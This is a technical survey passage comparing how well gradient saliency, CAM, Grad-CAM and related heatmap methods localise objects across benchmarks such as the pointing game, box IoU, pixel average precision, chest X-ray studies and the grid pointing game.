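Dabkowski and Gal (2017), in *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers*, added a baseline that the earlier comparisons lacked, a centred rectangle covering half the area of every image. Its error was 46.3%, lower than the 48.1% for CAM and the 57.8% for layer-wise relevance propagation. Dabkowski and Gal took most of the error figures for existing methods from Fong and Vedaldi, who had copied those for CAM and relevance propagation from Zhang and colleagues.

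By the same measure, gradient saliency improves on the fixed box by less than five points. In Zhou and colleagues' comparison on the original GoogLeNet, the two methods had estimated errors of 45% and 47%, about the same as a box drawn without looking at the photograph.

The baseline does well because ImageNet objects are large. Dabkowski and Gal also tried a box around the entire image, which had an error of 59.7%. The IoU of this box is the fraction of the image that the object's box fills, so in about 40% of the images at least one object's box fills more than half the image. On these images, a heatmap that spreads over most of the image can produce a correct box without locating the object precisely.

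Dabkowski and Gal's own method had an error of 36.9% for GoogLeNet. They trained a second network on 250,000 images to predict a mask that preserves the evidence for a class while leaving too little outside it for the classifier to recognise the class. They also proposed a score that doesn't use annotated boxes. It takes the tightest rectangular crop around the salient region, enlarges it to the classifier's input size, and computes

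$$s = \log\bigl(\max(a,\,0.05)\bigr) - \log p,$$

where $a$ is the crop's share of the image area and $p$ is the probability of the class on the crop. Low values are better, because they mean that the classifier recognises the class from a small crop. The average was 0.284 for the annotated boxes, 0.318 for the trained masks, 0.415 for excitation backpropagation, 0.451 for gradients and 0.645 for the central box. The order matches that of the box errors, although the gap between gradients and the central box looks more substantial here. Dabkowski and Gal did not compute this score for CAM.

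### The pointing game

Zhang and colleagues designed the pointing game to test whether a heatmap can find a named object in a crowded scene. They compute a heatmap for each class present in a photograph and find its highest point. The point scores a hit if it falls on any annotated instance of that class, and a miss otherwise. The accuracy for a class is

$$\mathrm{Acc} = \frac{\text{hits}}{\text{hits}+\text{misses}},$$

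and the final score is the average over classes, so rare classes count as much as common ones.

The test uses two collections of photographs that often show several kinds of object, PASCAL VOC07 (4,952 test images and 20 classes) and COCO (40,137 validation images and 80 classes). Zhang and colleagues retrained only the output layer of each network to recognise these classes. They enlarged the annotated regions by 15 pixels to make the comparison fairer to CAM, which has a coarse grid, and slightly blurred the gradient maps, which improved the maps' scores. They also report results for a difficult subset, in which the named class covers less than a quarter of the image and at least one other class is present.

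The accuracies on GoogLeNet, in percent, were as follows (all images / difficult subset):

| Heatmap | VOC07 | COCO |
|---|---|---|
| Centre baseline | 69.5 / 42.6 | 27.7 / 19.4 |
| Deconvolution | 74.3 / 49.4 | 35.7 / 27.9 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 72.8 / 50.2 | 40.2 / 32.7 |
| Gradient saliency | 79.3 / 61.4 | 42.6 / 36.3 |
| CAM | 80.8 / 61.9 | 41.6 / 35.0 |
| Excitation backpropagation | 79.3 / 60.4 | 43.6 / 37.1 |
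| Contrastive excitation backpropagation | 85.1 / 72.3 | 53.8 / 48.3 |

Gradients and CAM are practically tied. CAM leads by 1.5 points on all VOC07 images and trails by one point on COCO, although its boxes are much worse on ImageNet. The centre baseline again accounts for much of the score on VOC07, where always pointing at the middle scores 69.5%. The difficult subset is more informative, because gradients and CAM both exceed the baseline there by about 19 points.

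### Why the contrastive map points well and boxes badly

Subtracting the map for "not an elephant" from the map for "elephant" tends to leave only the most distinctive part of the animal, such as its trunk. This is enough for a hit in the pointing game, where the size of the bright region doesn't matter. But a box around the trunk has a low IoU because most of the animal lies outside it.

The tuned threshold supports this explanation. For the contrastive map, the best multiple of the mean was 0, the lowest value tried, so the box enclosed every positive pixel. Even at this threshold the error was 57.0%, close to the 59.7% for a box around the whole image. Some of the boxes may have been too large, because a single weak positive pixel in a corner can stretch a box. A higher threshold would have cut the object down to its most distinctive part.

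The choice of photographs also affects the rankings. Subtraction helps most when the map's highest point might otherwise fall on another object. On VOC07 it raises the accuracy of excitation backpropagation by 5.8 points overall and by 11.9 on the difficult subset, where a competing class is always present. Most ImageNet photographs contain one dominant object, so subtraction offers little benefit in the box test, which also penalises the loss of the object's body.

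Subtraction does not help every method. When Zhang and colleagues applied it to deconvolution, accuracy on the difficult VOC07 subset rose from 49.4% to 67.7%. CAM stayed at 61.9%, because reversing the final weights flips the sign of every cell, so subtracting the reversed map doubles the original. Gradient saliency takes magnitudes, which discards the sign, so the reversed map is identical to the original and subtracting it leaves zero everywhere.

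A third experiment in the same paper separates an object's position from its extent. Zhang and colleagues used a network trained on image tags to find the region that a phrase in a photograph's caption refers to. An existing segmentation program proposed 500 regions per photograph, and they used the heatmap only to rank these regions. They gave each region $R$ the score $S_R/A_R^{\gamma}$, where $S_R$ is the heat inside it, $A_R$ is its area and $\gamma$ is a tuned constant.

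The contrastive map is no longer near the bottom when something else supplies the object's outline. Its top-ranked region was right for 26.2% of phrases, compared with 28.5% for plain excitation backpropagation, 24.3% for gradients and 21.7% for CAM. For objects whose boxes cover less than a quarter of the image, the contrastive map was clearly best at 21.2%, compared with 15.0%, 7.6% and 6.5% for the other methods in the same order.

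### Pointing with the option to reject a class

In the ordinary pointing game, the named class is always in the photograph. Selvaraju and colleagues instead computed heatmaps for the network's five highest-scoring classes, some of which may be absent. If the heatmap's maximum is below a threshold, the software rejects the class, and a correct rejection counts as a hit. Grad-CAM scored 70.58% in this version, compared with 60.30% for contrastive excitation backpropagation.

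Correct rejections can make up a large part of such a score. Zhang and colleagues computed about 116,000 heatmaps for the 40,137 COCO images, one for each class present, so each image contained 2.9 classes on average. If Selvaraju and colleagues used similar photographs, at least two of the five predicted classes were absent on average, and software that rejected all five would score over 40%.

The contrastive method is poorly suited to this task. Its probabilities add up to one before the subtraction, whether or not the network has found the class, so the height of the map is probably a poor indicator of whether the class is present. Selvaraju and colleagues observed that the method highlights arbitrary regions for absent classes. Grad-CAM's values, by contrast, depend directly on the strength of the activations. This test also measures whether a heatmap stays dark when the class is absent,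 so Grad-CAM's ten-point lead does not contradict the earlier pointing results.

Fong and Vedaldi ran the ordinary pointing game on a subset of COCO. The contrastive map scored 51.0%, Grad-CAM 41.1%, the learned mask 37.5% and gradient saliency 36.4%. They had not expected the mask to do well, because the method is designed to find the smallest region that matters to the classifier, and that region may be a misleading cue outside the object.

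### The pointing game on other networks

The near tie between gradients and CAM did not carry over to other networks. Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019), in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, reimplemented the pointing game for VGG16 and ResNet50. The table sets their results beside those of Zhang and colleagues for GoogLeNet (all images / difficult subset):

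| Dataset and network | Gradient saliency | CAM or Grad-CAM | Contrastive excitation backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|
| VOC07, GoogLeNet | 79.3 / 61.4 | 80.8 / 61.9 | 85.1 / 72.3 |
| VOC07, VGG16 | 76.3 / 56.9 | 86.6 / 74.0 | 79.9 / 66.5 |
| VOC07, ResNet50 | 72.3 / 56.8 | 90.4 / 82.3 | 90.7 / 82.1 |
| COCO, GoogLeNet | 42.6 / 36.3 | 41.6 / 35.0 | 53.8 / 48.3 |
| COCO, VGG16 | 37.7 / 31.4 | 54.2 / 49.0 | 49.7 / 44.3 |
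| COCO, ResNet50 | 35.0 / 29.4 | 57.3 / 52.3 | 58.5 / 53.6 |

On VOC07, Grad-CAM leads gradients by 10 points with VGG16 and 18 with ResNet50. Zhang and colleagues had found almost the same accuracy for gradients with VGG16 (76.0 / 56.8), so a poor reimplementation of gradient saliency is unlikely to explain the lead on that network. A finer grid might help Grad-CAM on VGG16, but it can't explain the larger lead on ResNet50, whose last feature maps are as coarse as GoogLeNet's. How the two methods compare therefore depends heavily on the network, and gradients do unusually well with GoogLeNet, which most of the early comparisons used.

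Scores for gradients also vary more between implementations. *RISE* (2018) lists a VOC07 accuracy of 65.8% for gradient saliency on ResNet50, over six points below Fong and colleagues' figure. For CAM it lists 90.6%, almost exactly their result for Grad-CAM. On COCO with GoogLeNet, Fong and Vedaldi's score for gradients is six points below Zhang and colleagues', while their Grad-CAM score is within a point of the earlier CAM score. The amount of blurring, for instance, can easily change which pixel is brightest in a speckled map, but it hardly moves the peak of a smooth blob.

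Fong and colleagues' own method searches for the mask of a fixed area that keeps the class score highest when everything outside it is blurred. With VGG16, it had the best result on VOC07 (88.0 / 76.1), but Grad-CAM scored higher on COCO. Grad-CAM also scored higher on both datasets with ResNet50. The search is far slower than Grad-CAM, taking 1,600 optimisation steps for each area.

### How much of the heat falls on the object?

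Neither pointing nor boxing takes the whole heatmap into account. A pointing score ignores everything except the highest value, and a box depends only on which pixels pass a threshold. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Score-CAM*, introduced the energy-based pointing game, which measures the share of the heatmap's total that lies inside the annotated box:

$$\text{share} = \frac{\sum_{(i,j)\,\in\,\text{box}} H_{ij}}{\sum_{(i,j)} H_{ij}},$$

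where $H_{ij}$ is the heatmap's value at pixel $(i,j)$. They used 500 ImageNet photographs in which the class had one box covering at most half the image. Gradient saliency placed 41.3% of its heat inside the box, integrated gradients 44.7% and Grad-CAM 48.1%. Their own method, Score-CAM, reached 63.7%.

A uniform heatmap would score the box's share of the image. Wang and colleagues don't report the average size of the boxes, so it's hard to tell how far 41.3% is above that baseline.

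The measure also depends on the heatmap's background level. Suppose an object fills a fifth of the image, and the heatmap is 10 on the object and 2 everywhere else. The share on the object is 2/(2 + 1.6), or 56%. Subtracting 2 from every pixel raises the share to 100% without moving the highest point. This probably explains the low score of *RISE*. It covers random parts of a photograph and adds up the masks in proportion to the network's output, which leaves some heat almost everywhere. RISE had the lowest share in Wang and colleagues' comparison, at 36.3%, but matched Grad-CAM in Fong and colleagues' pointing test on VOC07 with VGG16.

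Raatikainen and Rahtu (2022), in *The Weighting Game*, replace the box with the object's outline, widened by a few pixels, and average the share over every class in every COCO validation image. Two of their example heatmaps count as hits in the pointing game, but the one for "zebra" has 61.6% of its heat on the animals and the one for "person" has only 14.7% on people. A heatmap for "horse" with 64.6% of its heat in the right place counts as a miss in the pointing game because its peak falls just outside the outline.

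Their comparison includes guided backpropagation but not ordinary gradient saliency. On ResNet50, Grad-CAM placed 30.5% of its heat on the object and guided backpropagation placed 24.5%. Their pointing accuracies were further apart, at 38.0% and 25.9%. Three other CAM variants, Grad-CAM++, LayerCAM and Ablation-CAM, had higher pointing accuracy than guided backpropagation, at 29% to 30%, but placed only 20% to 21% of their heat on the object. Both tests used the same network, photographs and heatmaps, so the difference between the tests alone explains why these three variants rank above guided backpropagation on one and below it on the other.

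Coarse maps are at a disadvantage when the object is small. One cell of a 7-by-7 grid covers 2% of the image, and enlarging the map spreads its heat into neighbouring cells. For objects that fill less than 10% of the image, Grad-CAM's share on ResNet50 fell to 11.9%. Guided backpropagation's share was even lower, at 8.4%, despite its pixel-level detail.

The following table matches each test to the property it rewards and the heatmaps that did best in the comparisons above.

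| Test | What earns a high score | Which heatmap it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Box around the largest region above 20% of the maximum (Zhou and colleagues) | Full extent, in one connected piece | CAM, slightly ahead of gradients with colour segmentation on the original GoogLeNet |
| Box around all pixels above a multiple of the mean (Zhang and colleagues) | Full extent, even if the bright pixels are scattered | Excitation backpropagation; gradients ahead of CAM |
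| Pointing game | One peak on the object | Contrastive excitation backpropagation on GoogLeNet; Grad-CAM well ahead of gradients on VGG16 and ResNet50 |
| Pointing with rejection (Selvaraju and colleagues) | A peak on the object, and low values for absent classes | Grad-CAM |
| Ranking proposed regions (Zhang and colleagues) | Heat concentrated in the right region | Excitation backpropagation, with the contrastive version best for small objects; gradients ahead of CAM |
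| Heat inside the box (Wang and colleagues) | Little heat outside the object's box | Score-CAM; Grad-CAM ahead of gradients |
| Weighting Game (Raatikainen and Rahtu) | Little heat outside the object's outline | Grad-CAM, ahead of guided backpropagation on both convolutional networks |

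## Does the gap remain when training, threshold and classification accuracy are controlled?

CAM still localises better than gradient methods when both use the same trained networks, the true class and a score that doesn't depend on one threshold. Choe, Oh and colleagues (2020) ran this comparison in *Evaluation for Weakly Supervised Object Localization*, using photographs from OpenImages, a collection with outlined objects. Averaged over three networks, CAM scored 60.5, integrated gradients 57.5 and gradient saliency 54.8. A baseline that put a blob in the middle of every image scored 46.7. CAM's lead varies a lot between networks, and on one network integrated gradients comes within a point of CAM.

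### Why image labels are not enough

Choe and colleagues call localisation from image labels ill-posed, meaning that the labels alone don't determine the answer. Their argument treats a heatmap as a score for each patch of the photograph. It then assumes an ideal classifier, whose score for a patch is the true probability that an image with such a patch has the label "duck". To put numbers on the example of ducks and water, Choe and colleagues give six patches these values in their conference paper:

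| Patch | Probability of "duck" | Part of the duck? |
|---|---|---|
| Head | 0.8 | Yes |
| Body | 0.7 | Yes |
| Body | 0.7 | Yes |
| Water | 0.4 | No |
| Feet | 0.3 | Yes |
| Dirt | 0.1 | No |

A threshold of 0.35 keeps the water and drops the feet. Choe and colleagues prove that a perfect threshold exists only if every patch on the object predicts the class at least as strongly as every patch in the background.

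Bayes' rule shows what decides the order of the feet and the water:

$$\frac{p(\text{duck}\mid\text{feet})}{p(\text{duck}\mid\text{water})} = \frac{p(\text{feet}\mid\text{duck})}{p(\text{water}\mid\text{duck})}\cdot\frac{p(\text{water})}{p(\text{feet})}.$$

Suppose a tenth of all patches come from duck photographs. Webbed feet make up 2% of the patches in those photographs and 0.5% of the patches elsewhere, where they belong to geese. Water makes up 40% of the patches in duck photographs and 5% elsewhere. The probability of "duck" is then 0.31 for a patch of feet and 0.47 for a patch of water, so any threshold that keeps the feet also keeps the water. If water made up 15% of the patches elsewhere, the probability for a patch of water would fall to 0.23, and a threshold could keep the feet and exclude the water. Choe and colleagues therefore suggest adding photographs of water without ducks,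 or more duck photographs in which the feet are visible.

Rarity alone doesn't cause the problem. If webbed feet appeared only in photographs of ducks, the probability of "duck" given webbed feet would be 1, however rare the feet were. Choe and colleagues slightly overstate their result when they write that no weakly supervised method can succeed in such a case, because their proof covers only methods that rank patches by the probability of the class. Colour segmentation, for example, uses other information and might separate a brown duck from blue water.

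The argument is no reason to prefer CAM or gradients, since both depend on what the classifier learned from the same labels. It explains why researchers use location annotations even in work that is supposed to avoid them. According to Choe and colleagues, Singh and Lee chose a threshold after looking at a few results, and other groups compared settings on the test images.

### Equal tuning for every method

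The protocol allows annotations for tuning but gives every method the same amount. It splits each dataset into three sets. For the 100 classes in OpenImages, it uses 29,819 photographs with only labels to train the classifier, 2,500 with outlines to choose settings, and 5,000 for the final test. It splits ImageNet and CUB, a collection of 200 bird species, in the same way, with about ten annotated tuning images per class for ImageNet and about five for CUB.

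For each combination of method, network and dataset, Choe and colleagues drew 30 random settings, trained a classifier with each, and kept the one with the best localisation on the tuning images. Each setting included the learning rate, a mapping resolution of 14 by 14 or 28 by 28, and any parameters specific to the method. All methods trained for the same number of epochs on a given dataset. In the extended version of the paper, they score the network at the end of training, because localisation fluctuates strongly in the early epochs and the best intermediate score may be due to luck.

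The heatmap is always for the true class, so a misclassified image can still get a full localisation score. Choe and colleagues report classification accuracy separately, and it is a poor guide to localisation. On OpenImages, the InceptionV3 network they selected for CAM had the best CAMs of the three networks, although it classified 56.9% of images correctly, compared with 70.2% for VGG and 74.5% for ResNet50.

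### Scores without a fixed threshold

Researchers rescale heatmaps in different ways, so a 20% threshold doesn't mean the same thing in every paper. Even with the same rescaling, the best threshold depends on the shape of the map. For one photograph of a duck, Choe and colleagues found that the best threshold was 0.15 for CAM, 0.25 for Hide-and-Seek and 0.35 for ACoL. Hide-and-Seek, Singh and Lee's method, hides patches during training. ACoL erases the strongest region from the feature maps so that a second branch has to find other parts of the object. ACoL's map covered more of the duck than CAM's, but its best box had a lower IoU (0.66 compared with 0.73). A wider map can therefore seem to localise better at a fixed threshold even if its best box is no better.

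For datasets with boxes, the extended paper uses a measure called MaxBoxAccV2. Let $\mathrm{BoxAcc}(\tau,\delta)$ be the share of images in which some connected region above the threshold $\tau$ has a box with an IoU of at least $\delta$ with a true box. The score takes the best $\tau$ for each of three IoU requirements and averages the results:

$$\mathrm{MaxBoxAccV2} = \frac{1}{3}\sum_{\delta\in\{0.3,\,0.5,\,0.7\}}\ \max_{\tau}\ \mathrm{BoxAcc}(\tau,\delta).$$

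Suppose a test has only two photographs and two possible thresholds, with these IoUs:

| Threshold | Photograph 1 | Photograph 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.75 | 0.35 |
| 0.4 | 0.45 | 0.60 |

At $\delta = 0.3$, both photographs pass with either threshold, so accuracy is 100%. At 0.5, each threshold gets one photograph right, so accuracy is 50%. At 0.7, only the lower threshold gets one right, so the best accuracy is 50%. The score is the average of the three, 67%. Each photograph would pass at 0.5 with its own ideal threshold, but the measure uses one threshold for the whole test set. That threshold is chosen after the results are known, so the score shows how good the boxes could be, whereas a real system would need its threshold set in advance.

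OpenImages has outlines, which allow a score for individual pixels. Precision is the share of pixels above the threshold that lie on the object, and recall is the share of the object's pixels that are above the threshold. As the threshold falls through the values $\tau_1, \tau_2, \ldots$, recall rises from zero to one. Pixel average precision adds up the precision at each step, weighted by the gain in recall:

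$$\mathrm{PxAP} = \sum_l \mathrm{Prec}(\tau_l)\,\bigl[\mathrm{Rec}(\tau_l) - \mathrm{Rec}(\tau_{l-1})\bigr].$$

If the six patches in the duck image were pixels, lowering the threshold to 0.7 would select three of the four duck pixels with a precision of 1, which contributes 0.75 to the score. Lowering it to 0.4 adds only the water, so recall doesn't rise and the step contributes nothing. Lowering it to 0.3 adds the feet, and four of the five selected pixels then belong to the duck, which contributes 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2. The total is 0.95, and the ideal classifier loses the other 0.05 because it ranks water above feet. A map with the same value everywhere would score 0.67, the share of the image that the duck fills.

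The final measure, mPxAP, pools the pixels of all test images of a class before computing PxAP, then averages over classes. The score depends only on the order of the values, so squaring every value in every normalised map would leave it unchanged, even though the maps would look more sharply peaked.

### CAM and gradient maps from the same networks

Choe and colleagues supplied what the 2015 comparison had lacked, CAMs and gradient maps from the same modified networks, including a VGG with global average pooling. The scores are mPxAP on the OpenImages test set:

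| Heatmap | VGG | InceptionV3 | ResNet50 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAM | 59.2 | 63.6 | 58.7 | 60.5 |
| Integrated gradients | 58.6 | 57.3 | 56.7 | 57.5 |
| Gradient saliency | 55.6 | 55.1 | 53.7 | 54.8 |
| Integrated gradients with guided backpropagation | 54.5 | 57.5 | 51.7 | 54.6 |
| Guided backpropagation | 55.2 | 54.6 | 52.7 | 54.2 |
| SmoothGrad | 49.1 | 48.3 | 39.6 | 45.7 |
| SmoothGrad with guided backpropagation | 43.2 | 47.8 | 43.7 | 44.9 |
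| Centre baseline | 46.7 | 46.7 | 46.7 | 46.7 |

The paper reports a mean of 44.4 for SmoothGrad, but the three scores in its row average 45.7. Both means are below the centre baseline because of SmoothGrad's result on ResNet50.

CAM beats gradient saliency on every network, by 3.6 points on VGG, 5.0 on ResNet50 and 8.5 on InceptionV3. Differences in training or classification accuracy cannot explain this gap, because both methods use the same network and are given the class. But gradient saliency also carries information about location, since it beats the centre baseline by 8.1 points on average, compared with 13.8 for CAM.

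Integrated gradients closes about half of the gap to CAM. On VGG only 0.6 points remain, which is small compared with the effect of the training settings. In the conference paper, CAM's score on ResNet50 had a standard deviation of about 1.5 points across the random settings. CAM's 6.3-point lead on InceptionV3 is much harder to attribute to chance.

The choice of checkpoints may have favoured CAM a little. Choe and colleagues reused the networks from their CAM evaluation, whose learning rate and mapping resolution they had chosen to give good CAMs. Another learning rate might have produced better gradients. The result also comes from only one dataset and one measure. Choe and colleagues didn't compute MaxBoxAccV2 for gradient methods on ImageNet, where Zhang and colleagues had found that gradients gave better boxes than CAM.

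Choe and colleagues also helped the gradient maps, but not the CAMs, by applying a Gaussian blur, because they considered the raw gradient maps too noisy and peaked. On the tuning images, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad improved with more blur until the gains levelled off, and the final comparison used a "kernel size" of 127. If this is the width of the blurring window in pixels, the window spans more than half of a 224-pixel image, or about eight cells of a 14-by-14 CAM. If it is the Gaussian's standard deviation, the blur is stronger still.

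Either way, the test compared CAM with gradient maps that had lost their fine detail. The 5.7-point average gap therefore remained after a correction for speckle, and would probably have been wider without it. The scores are also weak evidence about the sharp pixel maps that papers usually print. Blur doesn't guarantee a good score, since SmoothGrad was blurred in the same way and still scored badly.

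Choe and colleagues conclude that SmoothGrad is not an effective way to localise objects. This may be too broad, because they tuned the number of noisy copies and the amount of blur but list no search over the amount of noise, to which the method is sensitive. They also found that integrated gradients computed with guided backpropagation did not improve when they averaged over more images between black and the photograph. They suggest this is because guided backpropagation mainly highlights edges, which stay in the same place as the photograph darkens.

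### Later methods based on CAM

Most of the progress reported since CAM disappeared under the same protocol. Between 2016 and 2019, published top-1 localisation accuracy rose from 49.4% to 62.3% on CUB and from 43.6% to 48.7% on ImageNet. But when Choe and colleagues tuned CAM and five newer methods with equal annotations, none of the five had a higher overall average than CAM.

The table gives CAM's scores and the newer methods' differences from CAM. Each number is an average over three networks. The metric is MaxBoxAccV2 for ImageNet and mPxAP for the other two datasets.

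| Method | ImageNet | CUB | OpenImages | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAM | 62.4 | 70.8 | 60.5 | 64.5 |
| CutMix | −0.2 | −1.0 | −0.4 | −0.5 |
| SPG | −0.2 | −1.4 | −1.0 | −0.9 |
| Hide-and-Seek | +0.2 | −1.9 | −2.4 | −1.4 |
| ADL | −0.7 | −1.2 | −3.3 | −1.8 |
| ACoL | −1.2 | −5.5 | −4.2 | −3.7 |

CutMix pastes patches from one training photograph into another. SPG trains the network with rough foreground masks made from its own activations, and ADL suppresses the strongest region in some training steps. All five were attempts to make CAM cover more of the object. On OpenImages, blurred integrated gradients scored 3.0 points below CAM but above both ADL and ACoL.

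Part of the earlier progress probably came from better classification. Hide-and-Seek and ACoL raised average classification accuracy by 2.8 and 2.3 points over CAM, which raises top-1 localisation accuracy even if the heatmaps get slightly worse. How the maps were normalised had a smaller effect on the ranking. When Choe and colleagues divided each map by its maximum without shifting the minimum, CutMix moved 0.2 points ahead of CAM and the other four methods stayed behind it.

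Tuning mattered most on CUB, where 66% of the random settings in the conference paper produced worse boxes than the centre baseline. Every photograph in CUB contains a bird, so a classifier can focus on the parts that distinguish species. Choe and colleagues expect adding photographs without birds to help, in line with their argument about ducks and water.

The annotated images were more useful for training than for tuning. A simple network trained on them to predict the object's mask averaged 72.3 overall, almost eight points above CAM. It overtook CAM with one annotated image per class on CUB and OpenImages, and with three on ImageNet. Someone who can annotate even a few images per class may therefore be better off training a localiser than choosing between CAM and gradients.

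### Chest X-rays and CT scans

Medical images are a harder test, because the abnormality is often small and has no clear edge. In *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020) trained classifiers on two sets of chest X-rays. One had outlines of pneumothorax (air trapped between the lung and the chest wall) and included 246 positive test cases. The other had boxes around signs of pneumonia and included 601 positive test cases. For each condition, they computed eight kinds of heatmap from one InceptionV3 network.

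Their fixed baseline is the average of all outlines or boxes in the training and validation images. It is harder to beat than a centred blob because it shows where the condition usually appears. They also trained networks directly on the annotations, a U-Net for pneumothorax and a RetinaNet for pneumonia. The table reports the area under the ROC curve, the probability that a random pixel inside the annotation has a higher value than a random pixel outside it, so chance is 0.5.

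| Map | Pneumothorax | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient saliency | 0.697 | 0.787 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.669 | 0.787 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.707 | 0.622 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.651 | 0.809 |
| XRAI | 0.800 | 0.890 |
| Average annotation | 0.730 | 0.886 |
| Network trained on annotations | 0.874 | 0.947 |

Grad-CAM localises pneumonia better than gradient saliency does, but pneumothorax worse. Arun and colleagues suggest that Grad-CAM's smooth maps suit boxes better than detailed outlines. Its grid in this study was only 10 by 10, and one cell can easily be wider than a thin strip of trapped air. Grad-CAM's pneumothorax scores also varied about twice as much between X-rays as gradient saliency's did.

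Arun and colleagues prefer the area under the precision-recall curve as their main measure, because a heatmap can score well on the ROC version merely by ranking the large healthy area low. On this measure, Grad-CAM did not differ significantly from the average outline for pneumothorax, while gradient saliency and integrated gradients were significantly worse. This suggests an advantage for Grad-CAM, contrary to the ROC result on the same X-rays. For pneumonia, Grad-CAM ranked second among the eight heatmaps.

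XRAI, a gradient method, scored highest for both conditions. It divides the X-ray into small regions, adds up the integrated gradients within each, and builds the map from the regions with the most attribution. This raised the area under the ROC curve by 0.13 for pneumothorax and 0.10 for pneumonia compared with plain integrated gradients. Both gains are larger than any difference between Grad-CAM and gradient saliency in the table. XRAI's precision-recall score for pneumothorax was still well below the U-Net's, at 0.224 compared with 0.404, while the average outline scored 0.142.

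The annotations may also miss some of what a classifier legitimately uses. A chest tube suggests that a patient has a pneumothorax, but much of the tube can lie outside the annotated outline. A heatmap that highlights the tube would then score lower, even if the network had relied on the tube.

Arun and colleagues also trained a second InceptionV3 for each condition and compared its maps with those of the first, using a measure of structural similarity on which identical maps score 1. The two pneumonia classifiers were almost equally accurate, with areas under the ROC curve of 0.936 and 0.940. Yet gradient saliency scored below 0.5 for both conditions, and Grad-CAM exceeded 0.5 only for pneumonia. The measure favours smooth maps, because scattered pixels rarely line up. Even so, the result is a good reason to compare methods on the same checkpoint, as Choe and colleagues did, instead of on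 two networks with similar accuracy.

In more recent studies of CT and other scans, Grad-CAM's accuracy varies widely between applications. In *Medical slice transformer for improved diagnosis and explainability on 3D medical images* (2025), a radiologist examined 150 maps from a three-dimensional ResNet and judged that 37 highlighted the right slice of the scan and none pointed accurately to the core of the lesion. *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* (2026) reports a mean IoU of 0.72 with radiologists' outlines and a pointing accuracy of 91% on 912 lung CT images. The few lesions the maps missed were mostly under 3 mm across or low in contrast. Neither study compared Grad-CAM with gradient saliency from the same network, so they don't show whether it keeps its lead over gradients.

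## How much of the difference comes from the network layer at which the map is read?

Choe and colleagues computed CAMs and gradient maps from the same networks, but they computed the CAMs at the last feature maps and the gradient maps at the input pixels. CAM's task is easier because a gradient map has to account for how each pixel affects the class score through every layer. A CAM takes the last feature maps as given and shows only how the network combines them, which in a ResNet50 involves one averaging step and one linear layer. CAM's lead might therefore come from the layer rather than from its weighting method.

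To separate the two, Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022), in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, applied each method at several layers of the same network. They split the network into two functions,

$$f(x) = f_{\text{explain}}\bigl(f_{\text{pre}}(x)\bigr),$$

and treat $f_{\text{pre}}$ as preprocessing. The heatmap then attributes the class score to the values of $f_{\text{pre}}(x)$. If $f_{\text{pre}}$ leaves the image unchanged, the result is a pixel map. If it contains all the convolutional layers, the result is a map at the last feature maps, where Grad-CAM normally works.

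### The grid pointing game

Their main test is the grid pointing game, which Böhle, Fritz and Schiele had introduced in 2021. It joins four photographs of different classes into a 2-by-2 grid, using only photographs that the network classifies with a confidence of at least 0.99. A method computes a heatmap of the whole grid for one of the four classes, and its score is the share of the positive values that fall in the right quarter:

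$$L_i = \frac{\sum_{p \in \text{quarter } i} A^+(p)}{\sum_{j=1}^{4}\sum_{p \in \text{quarter } j} A^+(p)}.$$

Here $A^+(p)$ is the heatmap's value at pixel $p$ if it is positive, and zero otherwise. If the positive values sum to 6, 2, 1 and 1 in the four quarters, and the class belongs to the first quarter, the score is 0.6. A uniform map scores 0.25.

The test needs no annotated boxes, and it doesn't penalise a network for using context. A classifier that recognises a duck partly by the water loses nothing, because the water is in the same quarter as the duck. A bias towards the centre of the image doesn't raise the score. But the score doesn't measure how much of the object the map covers, so a map that highlights only one ear in the correct quarter gets a perfect score.

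A map can also get a low localisation score because the network itself responds to other parts of the image. In one grid, the class score for a dog in the top left depended partly on a dog of another breed in the bottom right, because the two share low-level features. Rao and colleagues therefore also built a grid in which the other quarters cannot affect the class score.

### The same methods at the same layer

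Rao and colleagues computed 2,000 heatmaps per method on VGG11 and ResNet18, at the pixels, at a middle layer and at the last convolutional layer. The results at the two ends of the network were:

| Method | At the pixels | At the last convolutional layer |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient saliency | Close to chance | Slightly above chance on VGG11, at chance on ResNet18 |
| Input-times-gradient | Close to chance | About as good as Grad-CAM |
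| Integrated gradients | Close to chance | About as good as Grad-CAM |
| Grad-CAM | Median below chance on VGG11 | Good |

The gap between Grad-CAM and the two methods that multiply gradients by values almost disappears when all three use the last layer. This was inevitable on ResNet18, because the three formulas are essentially the same in networks that end in global average pooling and a linear layer. The VGG11 result is more informative, because several fully connected layers follow its feature maps, so the formulas can produce different maps.

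Grad-CAM fails at the pixel level because of how it weights feature maps. The only "feature maps" there are the photograph's red, green and blue values. Grad-CAM averages the gradient over all positions, so each colour gets a single weight for the whole grid. The map is a weighted sum of the three colour channels, and it can highlight the correct quarter only if the colours there happen to produce a higher sum. In the VGG11 examples, Grad-CAM and most related methods highlighted edges in all four photographs, whatever the class.

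*Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (Rao, Böhle and Schiele, 2023) extended the comparison to seven networks, including VGG19, ResNet152 and GoogLeNet, and to every depth. Input-times-gradient and integrated gradients improved steadily from the pixels to the last layer, while Grad-CAM and Ablation-CAM performed poorly until close to the end.

Other tests also show that CAM methods work poorly at early layers. *There and Back Again*, by Rebuffi, Fong and colleagues (2020), reports that features become less specific to the class towards the input. At an early layer, most of the information about the class's location is in how the gradient varies between positions, and Grad-CAM removes this variation by averaging. *Bagging Regional Classification Activation Maps for Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (2022) found that even PCS, a method designed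 for intermediate layers, had 30.97% lower pixel average precision at the first of a ResNet's four blocks than at the last.

### Why the gradient alone fails at the last layer

Reading the map at the last layer helps only if the map includes that layer's activations. Zhang and colleagues found this in 2016, when they took the largest gradient magnitude across feature maps at three layers of GoogLeNet, with grids 56, 14 and 7 cells wide along the shorter side. On the difficult VOC07 images, the pointing accuracy of gradient saliency changed little between the two finer layers, but at the last layer the maps were no longer meaningful. They explain that the gradient at this layer does not depend on the layer's activations, which hold the information about position.

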